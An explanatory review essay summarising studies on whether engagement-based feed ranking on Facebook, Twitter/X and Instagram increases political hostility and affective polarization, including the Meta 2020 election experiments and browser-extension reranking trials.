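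### What people shared before 2021, and in July 2024

The best-known evidence on engagement is now several years old. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) analyzed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress, most from 2016 to 2020. It counted the words in each post that referred to the other side, such as "leftist" or the name of an opposing politician. Each such word was associated with about 67 percent more shares, after adjusting for factors such as follower count, so a post that would otherwise get 100 shares would get 167 with one such word and about 279 with two. The increase per word was 41 percent for news outlets and 99 percent for members of Congress. Words about the account's own side made no significant difference, and each negative emotional word was associated with only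 14 percent more shares.

A post can mention the other side without being hostile. One of the most shared posts from the liberal outlets simply announced that President Trump had been impeached, and "Trump" counted as a word about the other side. Such words were associated with more than twice as many "angry" reactions on Facebook, which suggests that many of the posts stirred up hostility, though plain news can also make readers angry. The bigger problem is that the platforms' ranking may have produced some of the extra shares by showing these posts to more people. Rathje and colleagues acknowledge that their data are correlational and that they cannot tell what the algorithms contributed.

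*Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* (Marks, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) measured hostility more directly, using the language model GPT-4o to label 62,118 Facebook posts from July 2024 by 484 partisan American accounts. In the eight days before a gunman shot Donald Trump on July 13, hostile posts drew 43 percent more engagement than other posts on conservative accounts and about 46 percent more on liberal ones. After the shooting, expressions of solidarity drew 53 percent more engagement on conservative accounts, and hostile posts drew 20 percent more. After President Biden ended his campaign on July 21, solidarity drew 91 percent more engagement on liberal accounts, and hostility 79 percent more. So ranking by engagement would usually favor hostile posts, but in a crisis it might favor supportive ones even more.

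### Twitter's two feeds in February 2023

Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry posts however the feed is ordered. To separate the effect of ranking from the user's choice of accounts, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared two feeds for the same person. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets in each user's ranked feed while hiding the page. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts the user followed. Each participant then rated both sets of tweets, mixed in random order.

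Political tweets in the ranked feed were more partisan and more hostile toward their authors' opponents than those in the chronological feed, both by 0.24 SD, and angrier by 0.75 SD. The pattern was the same when GPT-4 labeled the tweets, which suggests that participants weren't just reading hostility into tweets they disagreed with.

After each political tweet, participants said whether it made them feel better or worse about each side. Tweets from the ranked feed made them feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 SD, and better about their own, by 0.08 SD. The first figure isn't comparable with the change of 0.027 SD that Stray and colleagues produced, because they measured people's general feelings about the parties, while participants here were asked directly for their reaction to a single tweet, seconds after reading it.

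The ranked feed showed readers more of the other side, whose share of political tweets was 16 percent, against 11 percent in the chronological feed. The share from the reader's own side was 50 percent, against 48 percent, so the ranked feed did not act as a filter bubble. But the ranked tweets were also angrier. On Facebook, by contrast, the extra posts that Levy's participants received came from news outlets, and hostility fell slightly.

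### What users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues also asked participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. Overall, participants rated the ranked tweets 0.06 SD higher than the chronological ones, but they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 SD lower. Twitter's internal tests had found that the ranked feed kept people on the platform longer. For political tweets, the ranking therefore seems to have fit people's habits better than their stated preferences.

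The researchers took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and built a feed from the ten that person most wanted to see. This feed contained less anger and less hostility than Twitter's ranked feed, but most of the drop in hostility came from fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds, and the two feeds did not differ significantly in their effect on how readers felt about either side.

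People objected to attacks on themselves and their allies, but much less to attacks on their opponents, which weakens the idea that algorithms force hostile posts on unwilling readers. With only twenty tweets to choose from, though, the feed could not include many polite posts from the other side, which people might have welcomed. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without tilting the feed further toward the reader's own side.

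The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. Fifty-six percent were Democrats, compared with 43 percent of the Twitter users in the 2020 American National Election Study. The effects on hostility and on feelings about the other side held among both left-leaning and right-leaning participants.

### Users' values and the posts X promoted in 2024

A later study of X, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), offers a possible explanation of why ranking departs from what people want. The researchers recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024 and gave them a standard questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security. They used a language model to identify which of these values were expressed in each post from accounts the participants followed,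 and estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the ranked feed.

They then used a rank correlation to compare the order of people's own values with the order in which the ranking favored them. A correlation of 1 means that the two orders are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. Posts from followed accounts matched people's values fairly well, at 0.30, for both parties. The values that the ranking promoted ran slightly against people's own, at −0.15, and the mismatch was larger for Democrats. Replying also differed from liking and reposting:

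| Compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

In a replication, the promoted values again conflicted with those of Democrats (−0.20) but aligned very slightly with those of Republicans (0.04). The evidence for a mismatch is therefore much stronger for Democrats.

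Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats reply to posts that offend their values, and that the algorithm treats those replies as a sign of interest and shows them more such posts. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of engagement, but Twitter's 2023 formula gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, if 7 of every 100 engagements were replies and the other 93 counted as likes, the replies would supply about two thirds of the total score and could therefore shape the feed more than the likes.

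The explanation is plausible, but the data behind it are limited. The researchers could label the values in only 961 engagements, by 149 people. If 6.8 percent of those were replies, the analysis used about 65 replies, divided between two parties. The researchers also did not test how the feeds would change if replies counted for more or less, and they say their explanation still needs a causal test.

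The results of Epstein and colleagues are evidence that engagement is a poor guide to what people value, but only indirect evidence that ranking promotes hostility. The study didn't measure outrage. The ranking favored posts expressing tradition, security and respect for rules over posts expressing care for others, and a person can write about border security calmly or with contempt. The figures for likes and reposts show people engaging with posts that match their values. They don't support the claim in Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* that users are more likely to engage with posts they disagree with than with more agreeable ones.

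### When active users set the order for everyone else

Ranking can also spread the tastes of the most active users to everyone else. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) built a website to study this in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. Participants saw ten articles about the same event from outlets across the political spectrum, clicked on one, and said whether they would like or share it. In a first experiment in May and June 2025, with 432 Americans, the articles appeared in random order. People on the far left said they would like or share about 50 percent of the articles they clicked on, and people on the far right about 47 percent, compared with 30 to 40 percent for moderates and centrists. Each step up the list also made an article about 9 percent more likely to be clicked, so the top article was roughly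 twice as likely to be clicked as the tenth.

In a second experiment, with 1,534 people, each participant's choices changed the order in which later participants saw the articles. One version gave an article 1 point per click and showed everyone the same list. The other added 100 points for a like or share and gave the left, the center and the right separate lists based only on their own group's choices. In the second version, a click from someone who likes or shares half of what they read adds an average of 51 points (1 + 0.5 × 100), while a click from someone who likes or shares 35 percent adds an average of 36.

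When the ranking counted only clicks, it favored centrist articles, which rose to an average rank of 2.4 out of ten. In the version with separate lists and extra points, far-right articles climbed from an average rank of 7.7 to 3.2 for right-leaning participants, and far-left articles from 6.0 to 4.1 for left-leaning ones. Both groups clicked about 20 percent more on the most extreme articles from their own side. Whether ranking by popularity favors extreme articles therefore depends heavily on which kinds of engagement a platform rewards, and whose.

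D'Ignazi and colleagues measured "audience polarization", the average political position of the outlets that right-leaning participants clicked on minus the same average for left-leaning participants. This is neither opinion polarization nor affective polarization, because the study did not measure whether anyone's views or feelings changed. It doesn't measure hostility either, since an article from a far-left outlet may be civil. The experiment changed personalization and the reward for likes and shares together, so it can't separate their effects, though in the researchers' simulations personalization widened the gap between the two audiences more than the reward did.

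### From promoted posts to hostile readers

The strongest evidence that ranking promotes hostile political posts is the comparison of Twitter's two feeds. About 46 percent of the political tweets in the ranked feed were hostile toward the author's opponents, compared with 38 percent in the chronological feed. Someone who reads ten political tweets would therefore see, on average, less than one more hostile tweet in the ranked feed. The difference would be larger if the ranked feed also contained more politics, but hostile tweets were common in both feeds. Users said the ranked feed's tweets made them feel worse about the other side, but the small difference in exposure is a reason to doubt that the ranked feed made them more hostile.

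A bad feeling after one tweet may also fade, or leave a settled opinion unchanged. A Democrat who already rates Republicans at 10 degrees can truthfully say that a tweet made her feel worse about them and still rate them at 10 a month later. That would fit the null result for affective polarization that Gauthier and colleagues found on X only months after these ratings. Milli and colleagues themselves caution that the reactions they recorded may not last.

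The same comparison could instead understate ranking's effect if ranking has already made the chronological feed more hostile by influencing whom users follow and what writers post.

A reply is just as uncertain a sign of what the person replying wants. If someone spends an evening arguing with a stranger about immigration, an algorithm can reasonably predict that she will reply again, but her replies don't show that she would choose to spend another evening that way. Even enjoyment can be a misleading sign of what people want. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, a 2023 experiment, people were more likely to choose the recommended items, and enjoyed them more, when the algorithm predicted their actual choices rather than what they ideally wanted. But they felt that their time was less well spent, and they were less inclined to use the service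 again.

X has changed its ranking since the 2023 and 2024 studies. In the code it published in 2026, a model called Grok controls which posts are selected, according to the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. In November 2026 X also added a label for posts that push people to reply. The label stops predicted replies from raising a post's score, but Mick could not confirm from the public code that it already affects the ranking. Even if it does, it may miss posts that attack the other party without asking for replies.

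## Replacing ranked feeds with chronological ones, and the reverse

If ranked feeds carry more hostile politics than chronological ones, people who get their news from ranked feeds might dislike the other party more than people who don't. Feezell, Wagner and Conroy (2021), in *Exploring the effects of algorithm-driven news sources on political behavior and polarization*, looked for such a difference in two nationally representative American surveys, one of young adults and one of the general population. They compared people who used other news sources with people who got news from sites whose algorithms are driven by either the reader's social contacts or the reader's own behavior. They found that users of the algorithmic sites participated more in politics, but found no link between using those sites and partisan polarization.

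Correlations like this are weak evidence either way, because people choose their news sources. Suppose algorithmic news widens a reader's thermometer gap by 3 degrees, but mostly attracts people whose gap would otherwise be 3 degrees narrower than average, perhaps because they are young and weakly attached to a party. A survey would show no difference despite the effect. If algorithmic news mostly attracted angry partisans instead, a survey would show a difference that the algorithm did not cause. Researchers can adjust for age and party, but not for traits the survey didn't measure.

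### Facebook and Instagram without ranking in late 2020

Random assignment avoids this problem. Andrew Guess, a political scientist at Princeton University, led an experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. It was published in 2023 as *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part. From September 24 to December 23, some kept the platform's ranked feed and the others got a chronological one. The experiment was part of the same collaboration with Meta as the study that reduced posts from like-minded sources, and ran over the same three months.

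Prithvi Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023) reports that participants in the control group spent 73 percent more time on Facebook each day than the average American monthly user. The researchers therefore weighted their main results to represent the wider population of users, using characteristics such as predicted ideology, number of friends and days active.

People with the chronological feed used the platforms much less. On Facebook their time fell by 21 percent, according to Eckles (2023), in *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*. Eckles, who worked for Facebook until 2017, had predicted 8 percent before seeing the results. He suspects a feedback loop in which people who log in less also post less, so they get fewer likes and comments and have less reason to log in again. Some of the time went to other apps. Over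 the whole study, participants with the chronological feed spent 2.2 more hours on TikTok and 5.6 more on YouTube.

What people saw on Facebook changed too. The table also includes a companion experiment, described below, that kept the ranking but removed reshared posts. The last row covers everything not in the first two rows, mostly sources in the political middle.

| Share of Facebook feed | Ranked | Chronological | Ranked, no reshares |
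|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% |
| Cross-cutting sources | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% |
| Everything else | 25.6% | 33.2% | 29.2% |

Facebook's ranking therefore gave people a larger share of posts from both sides, and a smaller share from the middle, than chronological order did. The chronological feed had a larger share of political news. Its share of posts from untrustworthy sources was more than two-thirds higher, though still small, and its share of uncivil posts was lower by almost half.

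These are shares of a feed that people spent less time reading. If the number of posts they saw fell in proportion to that time, someone with the chronological feed saw 79 posts for every 100 a control participant saw. About 38 came from like-minded sources, compared with 54 for the control participant, and about 15 came from cross-cutting sources, compared with 21. Both saw about 26 posts from other sources. On the same assumption, people with the chronological feed saw well under half as many uncivil posts as control participants, but about a third more posts from untrustworthy sources.

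### No detectable change in hostility

None of this significantly changed affective polarization or opinion polarization on either platform. The strength of this evidence depends on its precision, and Eckles notes that the standard errors for survey outcomes were 0.01 SD or more. The 95 percent confidence intervals therefore extended about two standard errors, or at least 0.02 SD, on each side of the estimates. Based on the spread of thermometer gaps in 1978, 0.02 SD is about half a degree, or a little under a year of the American trend. The weighted estimates were less precise than the unweighted ones.

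The experiment could detect some small effects. In the unweighted results, the chronological feed reduced people's knowledge of recent news by 0.035 SD, with an interval from −0.061 to −0.008. The experiment would probably also have detected an effect of that size on hostility. But a decrease in hostility of 0.027 SD, which redesigned feeds produced in 2024, would have been close to the limit of what it could detect.

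In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Cunningham, an economist who worked at Facebook and Twitter, puts the effect on affective polarization at less than 0.03 SD in this experiment and its two companions on reshares and like-minded sources. He complains that most commentators discussed whether the feed changes "have an effect", when the experiments could only show that any effect was smaller than that. His complaint is fair, because the effects found in other feed experiments were about 0.03 SD.

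Meta was less cautious. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, Clegg (2023), the company's president of global affairs, wrote that there was little evidence that key features of its platforms alone cause harmful affective polarization. This is accurate for switching off ranking for individual users over three months, but the experiments cannot support it as a claim about the years before 2020 or about how ranking influences what politicians and publishers write.

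According to Princeton SPIA, Meta could reject research questions and designs only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the lead academics had the final say over the text. Michael Wagner, a social scientist whom the project asked to observe its work, called the studies rigorous and carefully checked, but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence. In University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, he adds that Meta's researchers expected the feed experiments to show no big effects and pushed to finish those papers first. That could have shaped the public's impression of the whole project, but it gives no reason to doubt the estimates.

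### Why a less uncivil feed might leave feelings unchanged

The null result may have occurred because the changes in content offset each other. Halving the share of uncivil posts might have made people less hostile, while more political news, more untrustworthy sources and fewer posts from the other side might have made them more hostile. Guess said in an interview with Grossmann (2023), *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, that many things changed at once and that their net effect was hard to predict. If so, the null result is weak evidence about the effect of any one change. An experiment that changed only the amount of hostile content could still find an effect, as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2024) later did on X.

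Another difficulty is the choice of a chronological feed as the comparison. Ravi Iyer and Schroeder (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies*, argue that it is a poor baseline on Facebook, where people have joined groups and followed pages on the understanding that ranking would hide most of the posts. (Ravi Iyer, who did not write the primer, spent more than four years at Meta working on the effects of its algorithms.)

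Without ranking, posts from every group and page get equal priority, so the accounts that post most often fill the feed. A chronological feed of only friends' original posts would probably look very different. This argument limits what the experiment can show about ranking in general, but it matters less for what would happen if Facebook simply turned its ranking off, as some campaigners had proposed.

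Participants' friends also still had ranked feeds, so whatever the ranking led those friends to share could reach the participants in chronological order.

Iyer and Schroeder also argue that short experiments rarely change stable attitudes. They mention an internal Facebook study, with a larger sample, in which large changes to the algorithm had no effect on people's well-being or on how meaningful they found their time on the platform. They recommend also asking people about specific experiences, such as whether they have recently seen a post that bothered them. Such questions would help measure exposure, but they would not replace a measure of hostility. Stable attitudes also cannot be the whole explanation, because subscribing to opposing news outlets in Levy's experiment shifted affective polarization slightly within about two months.

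### Removing reshared posts

A chronological feed still includes reshared posts, which may be the most inflammatory ones. In a second experiment over the same three months, also led by Guess, Facebook removed all reshared posts from some participants' feeds and left the ranking in place. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) found that these participants saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on fewer partisan news stories. Based on the figures in Prithvi Iyer's primer, their time on Facebook fell by about 5 percent, so removing reshares changed the content of the feed without reducing use as much as the chronological feed had.

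Affective polarization again did not change significantly. Eckles had expected removing reshares to reduce it by 0.02 SD, but the unweighted interval ran from −0.005 to 0.030 SD. At the 1978 spread, that range goes from a reduction of about 0.13 degrees to an increase of about 0.8 degrees. This is quite strong evidence that removing reshares for three months does not reduce hostility among people like the participants, but weaker evidence against a small increase.

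People whose feeds had no reshares knew less about the news, which was the only clear change in what they knew or thought. Guess told Grossmann that most political news on Facebook arrived through reshares, and that more of it came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. Removing reshares took away news from both kinds of source. The researchers were less sure that this loss of knowledge would extend to Facebook users in general.

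Iyer and Schroeder rightly emphasize that a single design choice greatly changed how much divisive political content people saw. The same experiment also shows that a large drop in exposure to political content over three months need not change how people feel about the other party, so auditing what a feed contains is a poor substitute for asking users how they feel.

### Facebook's emergency changes

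For part of these experiments, the control group had an emergency version of Facebook's ranking instead of the normal one it was supposed to represent. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the ranking around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. The article on the chronological feed did not report these changes.

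Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta to estimate that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 percent during a period that began on November 3, 2020. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency changes could account for a considerable part of this difference.

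The effect of the emergency changes can be roughly calculated by setting the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed at 100, which makes the share in the ranked feed 59. If the changes had cut the ranked figure by 24 percent, it would have been about 78 without them (59 / 0.76), and the difference between the feeds would shrink from 41 percent to 22 percent. This probably overstates the correction, since 40 of the experiment's 91 days came before November 3. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently, with Bagchi and colleagues using ratings of news outlets and Guess and colleagues counting any post by users with two or more reports against them. So the ranked feed may well have contained less untrustworthy content than the chronological one even without the emergency changes, but by a smaller margin.

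Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their article that testing a different alternative to the existing ranking might have changed the results. But that caveat is about the feed they gave the treatment group, and the objection is about the feed the control group kept.

The dispute mainly affects the claim that Facebook's ranking ordinarily protects people from untrustworthy content. The comparison of attitudes remains valid for the feeds people had in late 2020, because they were randomly assigned to them, but it is less certain that the result applies to Facebook at other times. If the emergency changes also removed partisan posts, which Bagchi and colleagues consider possible, the ranked feed may have been milder than usual and closer to the chronological one. Even so, uncivil posts made up nearly twice as large a share of the ranked feed as of the chronological one, and that difference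 had no detectable effect on hostility.

Bagchi and colleagues argue more generally that a company could improve its algorithm while it knows researchers are studying it. Academics now register their experiments in advance, but platforms do not announce most changes to their ranking, and the public still does not know when most of the 63 changes took effect.

### Switching X's ranking on and off in 2023

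Gauthier and colleagues tested the effects of both removing ranking, as the Facebook and Instagram experiment had done, and introducing it. They worked without X's cooperation, using the choice it gave users between a ranked "For you" tab and a chronological "Following" tab. YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. Before the experiment, 76 percent of them used the ranked feed, which was the default, and the rest used the chronological one. In July 2023 the researchers randomly assigned participants to either feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 3,759 had started on the ranked feed and 1,206 on the chronological one.

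This amounts to two experiments, and a single equation estimates both effects:

outcome = a + b₁ × (started chronological, assigned ranked) + b₂ × (started ranked, assigned chronological) + b₃ × (started ranked) + other traits

Each bracket equals 1 for the people it describes and 0 for everyone else. The effect of switching the ranking on is b₁, which compares people who moved to the ranked feed with people who started on the chronological feed and stayed there. The effect of switching it off is b₂, which makes the same comparison among people who started on the ranked feed. If ranking had a simple, reversible effect, b₂ would equal −b₁. The estimates, in standard deviations, look nothing like that for political opinions:

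| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All policy and news opinions combined | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization combined | −0.004 | 0.002 |

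All the effects of switching the ranking on were statistically significant except the last, and none of the effects of switching it off were. People who moved to the ranked feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues important to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change, while Democrats' opinions hardly moved, though the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

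Imprecision alone does not explain the missing reversal. The published figures for all opinions combined imply that switching the ranking off had an effect between about −0.03 and 0.06 SD, whereas a full reversal would have been −0.12 SD. Seven weeks on a chronological feed therefore fell far short of undoing the change that seven weeks on a ranked feed had produced in other people.

Switching the ranking on had no detectable effect on partisanship or affective polarization, so there was no effect for switching it off to reverse. The interval for switching it off runs very roughly from −0.025 to 0.03 SD. This is slightly narrower than the interval for switching it on because more participants had started on the ranked feed.

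### More activists, less news, same feelings

This null result is more surprising than the one on Facebook, because the feeds on X contained far more political content. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. About half of the posts in the ranked feed and 47 percent of those in the chronological feed were political, compared with about 7 percent for the median Facebook user in 2020.

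The ranking also changed which kinds of accounts appeared in the feed. Posts from news organizations made up 27 percent of the chronological feed but 11 percent of the ranked one, while the share from political activists rose from 22 to 27 percent. Seven weeks of the ranked feed had no detectable effect on affective polarization, even though Levy's results with opposing news outlets seem to suggest that this mix would make people more hostile.

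Part of the reason may be that the ranked feed also showed people posts from the other side. Among the political posts shown to Democrats, 9.3 percent were conservative in the ranked feed, compared with 5.4 percent in the chronological one. For Republicans and independents, 54.2 percent were conservative in the ranked feed and 52.4 percent in the chronological one. However, the ranking favored activists from the user's own side more strongly than those from the other side.

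Gauthier and colleagues suggest that partisanship and affective polarization are too rigid to change quickly, while opinions about current events, such as a new criminal investigation, are more flexible. This rigidity may explain why the effect was small, but Piccardi's experiment on the same platform changed affective polarization by altering how many hostile posts people saw. The difference between X's two ordinary feeds may just have been too small, or too mixed, to do the same.

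An average near zero could also result from opposite changes in the two parties. If conservative posts made Republicans colder toward Democrats and Democrats a little warmer toward Republicans, one gap would widen and the other would narrow. But since Democrats' political opinions hardly changed, their feelings probably didn't change enough to cancel a large change among Republicans.

### Accounts that stay after the ranking is gone

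Gauthier and colleagues begin their explanation of the one-way effect on opinions with the accounts people follow. They collected the follow lists of 2,387 participants after the experiment. Among those who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7 percent of the people assigned to the ranked feed followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The share following any political activist rose from 12.0 to 14.4 percent, which was not quite significant. On a finer measure, following of conservative activists rose by 0.18 SD, while following of liberal accounts and news outlets did not change significantly. Switching the ranking off did not significantly change whom people followed.

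If users start following activists while on the ranked feed, they should keep seeing those activists' posts if they later choose the chronological feed. To test this, the researchers examined the chronological feeds that participants had, or would have had, at the end of the experiment. For people who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher, an increase of 60 percent.

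Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the Facebook and Instagram experiment found no political effects partly because participants had already used ranked feeds for years. Their friends, groups and pages would already reflect what the ranking had shown them, regardless of the order in which posts appeared during the experiment.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than that for the change in opinions. Fewer than 600 of the people with known follow lists had started on the chronological feed, so the difference between 8.0 and 11.7 percent amounts to about ten people. The estimate for conservative posts in the chronological feed has an interval from 2.6 to 15.5 percentage points. The researchers also did not randomly prevent some people from following new accounts, which would have shown whether the follows caused the change in opinions or merely accompanied it.

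Lasting follows can explain why an effect that appears when ranking is turned on remains when it is turned off. But on X, turning ranking on did not change affective polarization, so lasting follows cannot explain why turning it off did not change it either. Ranking could still have raised hostility on Facebook before 2020, with the effect becoming permanent. The X experiment shows how that could happen but offers no evidence that it did for affective polarization.

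### Who had chosen the chronological feed

The comparison between switching the ranking on and switching it off has another weakness. People were randomly assigned a feed for the experiment, but not the feed they had used before it. Those who started on the chronological feed had actively chosen it. They were slightly older than the others, more likely to have a college degree (63 percent compared with 56 percent), and more likely to use X for serious news. Perhaps their opinions would have changed under the ranked feed and changed back after they left it, while the people who had stayed with the default were less responsive to any feed.

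Gauthier and colleagues tested this by reweighting each group to match the other on traits such as age, race and education, and the results held. They also used those traits to predict each person's starting feed, and found that the predicted feed, unlike the actual one, made no significant difference to the effects. They acknowledge that neither test accounts for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, which could affect both the choice of feed and the response to it.

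Users' preferences only partly explain which feed they were on. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46 percent of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26 percent algorithmic ones, although the heaviest users leaned toward algorithmic feeds. If X users in 2023 felt similarly, the group that started on the ranked feed probably included many people who had never changed the default setting, as well as people who liked the ranking. Personality differences would then be a less complete explanation for why there was no reversal.

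Twitter had introduced its ranked feed seven years earlier, so many of the people who started the experiment on the chronological feed had probably used the ranked one before switching away. They may have followed some of their accounts while using it. For them, the experiment turned ranking back on, and any hostility that their earlier use of it had produced would already have been present in both groups when the seven weeks began.

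## Changing how much hostile or bridging content a feed shows

Switching a feed from ranked to chronological order changes many things at once, so a null result is weak evidence about any one of them. Other experiments have left the platform's ranking in place and changed how much the feed shows of one kind of content, such as posts attacking the other party or posts that people on both sides might value. Two large experiments of this kind found small effects on affective polarization.

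### Reordering a feed from outside the platform

Researchers can change what a feed shows without the platform's help by using a browser extension that participants install. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used one on X in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), later published in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). When a participant opened the ranked feed, the extension intercepted the list of posts and sent it to the researchers' server, where a large language model scored them. The extension then displayed the posts in a new order. The feed took about three seconds longer to open for everyone, including the control groups.

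Suppose X sends 40 posts and the model labels four of them hostile. The extension moves those four to the end, so someone who stops after 30 posts sees none of them. In the original order, that person would have seen about three.

This experiment tests a type of content, not X's algorithm as a whole, because the algorithm had already chosen the posts for everyone, including the control groups.

An extension also lets researchers work without depending on a company, whereas the academics who worked with Meta depended on it. But an extension works only on websites opened in a browser. Saveski told Makin, writing for *Scientific American*, that phone apps are technically harder, though the team is exploring them.

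### Ten days on X with less hostility, or more

Piccardi and colleagues recruited American X users between July 7 and August 14, 2024, and 1,256 of them completed the study. All were Democrats or Republicans, and politics or social issues made up at least 5 percent of their feeds.

The language model first picked out political posts, then checked each one for eight attitudes:

- hostility toward the other party
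- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- a wish to keep a social distance from the other side
- biased judgment of politically charged facts

A post that expressed at least four of these counted as "antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity". For example, a post would qualify if it called Democrats traitors, told Republicans never to trust or work with them, and demanded that officials throw out their votes, but an angry post about a tax plan normally would not. Even by this fairly strict definition, a third of the political posts that participants saw before the treatment began were hostile, or about 11 percent of everything they saw.

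The researchers ran two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. Nobody's feed changed for the first three days. Over the next seven, the extension moved hostile posts far down the treatment group's feeds in one experiment, which cut that group's exposure to them by 91 percent. In the other, it added about one hostile post per 30 posts to the treatment group's feeds, which raised exposure by 23 percent. The added posts came from other participants' feeds and matched the reader's own politics.

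The day after the experiment ended, people who had seen less hostility rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who had seen more hostility rated it 2.5 degrees colder than their control group did (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals barely exclude zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. Together they are more convincing because they came from different participants with separate control groups, and the effects went in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. The effects did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

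In a summary for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Beckwith writes that even small changes in exposure can measurably influence feelings toward the other party. This describes the experiment that added hostile posts better than the one that removed almost all of them. The average participant viewed 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile, so one treatment removed roughly 15 hostile posts a day and the other added about 4, but the two effects were similar in size. Attacks from a reader's own side may change feelings more than the usual mix of hostile posts, but the intervals are also wide enough that the true effects could be quite different.

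Participants might have guessed what the researchers wanted and answered accordingly. This seems unlikely to explain much of the result, because 74 percent said the extension had not affected their experience of X, and others guessed at changes it had not made.

The researchers also placed short surveys in the feed, which showed somewhat larger changes in warmth, of 3.2 degrees with less hostility and 2.6 with more. On a scale from 0 to 100, anger fell by about 5 points with less hostility and rose by about 5 with more, and sadness moved by about 4 points in the same directions. Calm and excitement did not change. When the final survey asked about emotions over the whole week, the groups no longer differed significantly. The change in mood was probably brief, while the change in feelings toward the other party was still measurable a day later, though one day is too short to show that it would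 last.

### Whether less hostility costs engagement

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on how often people opened X, how long they stayed, or how much they posted, liked or reshared. The reshare figures are too noisy to support their argument that any effect would probably be small. People who saw more hostile posts reshared 1.07 percent of what they saw, compared with 0.52 percent in their control group. People who saw fewer reshared 0.46 percent, compared with 0.74 percent in theirs. Neither difference was statistically significant, but a real doubling of reshares would matter a great deal to a platform.

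In a further analysis, political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than moderate ones. Rathje and colleagues had found that posts mentioning the other side were shared much more. However, they studied posts by news outlets and members of Congress, mostly from before 2021, and many of those posts would express fewer than four hostile attitudes.

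### Bridging-based ranking and four alternatives

A feed could also promote content that improves relations between the sides. Bridging-based ranking favors posts that appeal to groups that usually disagree, while engagement-based ranking counts approval equally no matter which group it comes from.

Suppose equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans see two posts. The first attacks a Republican senator, and 60 percent of Democrats and 4 percent of Republicans like it, an average of 32 percent. The second is about a flooded town rebuilding its school, and 25 percent of Democrats and 23 percent of Republicans like it, an average of 24 percent. Ranking by average likes puts the attack first. A simple bridging rule could instead score each post by the percentage who liked it in whichever party liked it less, which would put the school post first, with 23 percent against 4 percent.

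In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues tested five "rankers" on 9,386 people using Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. The extension took the top 30 to 50 items from each platform, and the researchers' server could reorder them, delete some or add others. Expert judges chose three of the rankers in a competition, and the team chose the other two, which use Google's Perspective text classifiers. The Google unit that makes these classifiers helped fund the experiment.

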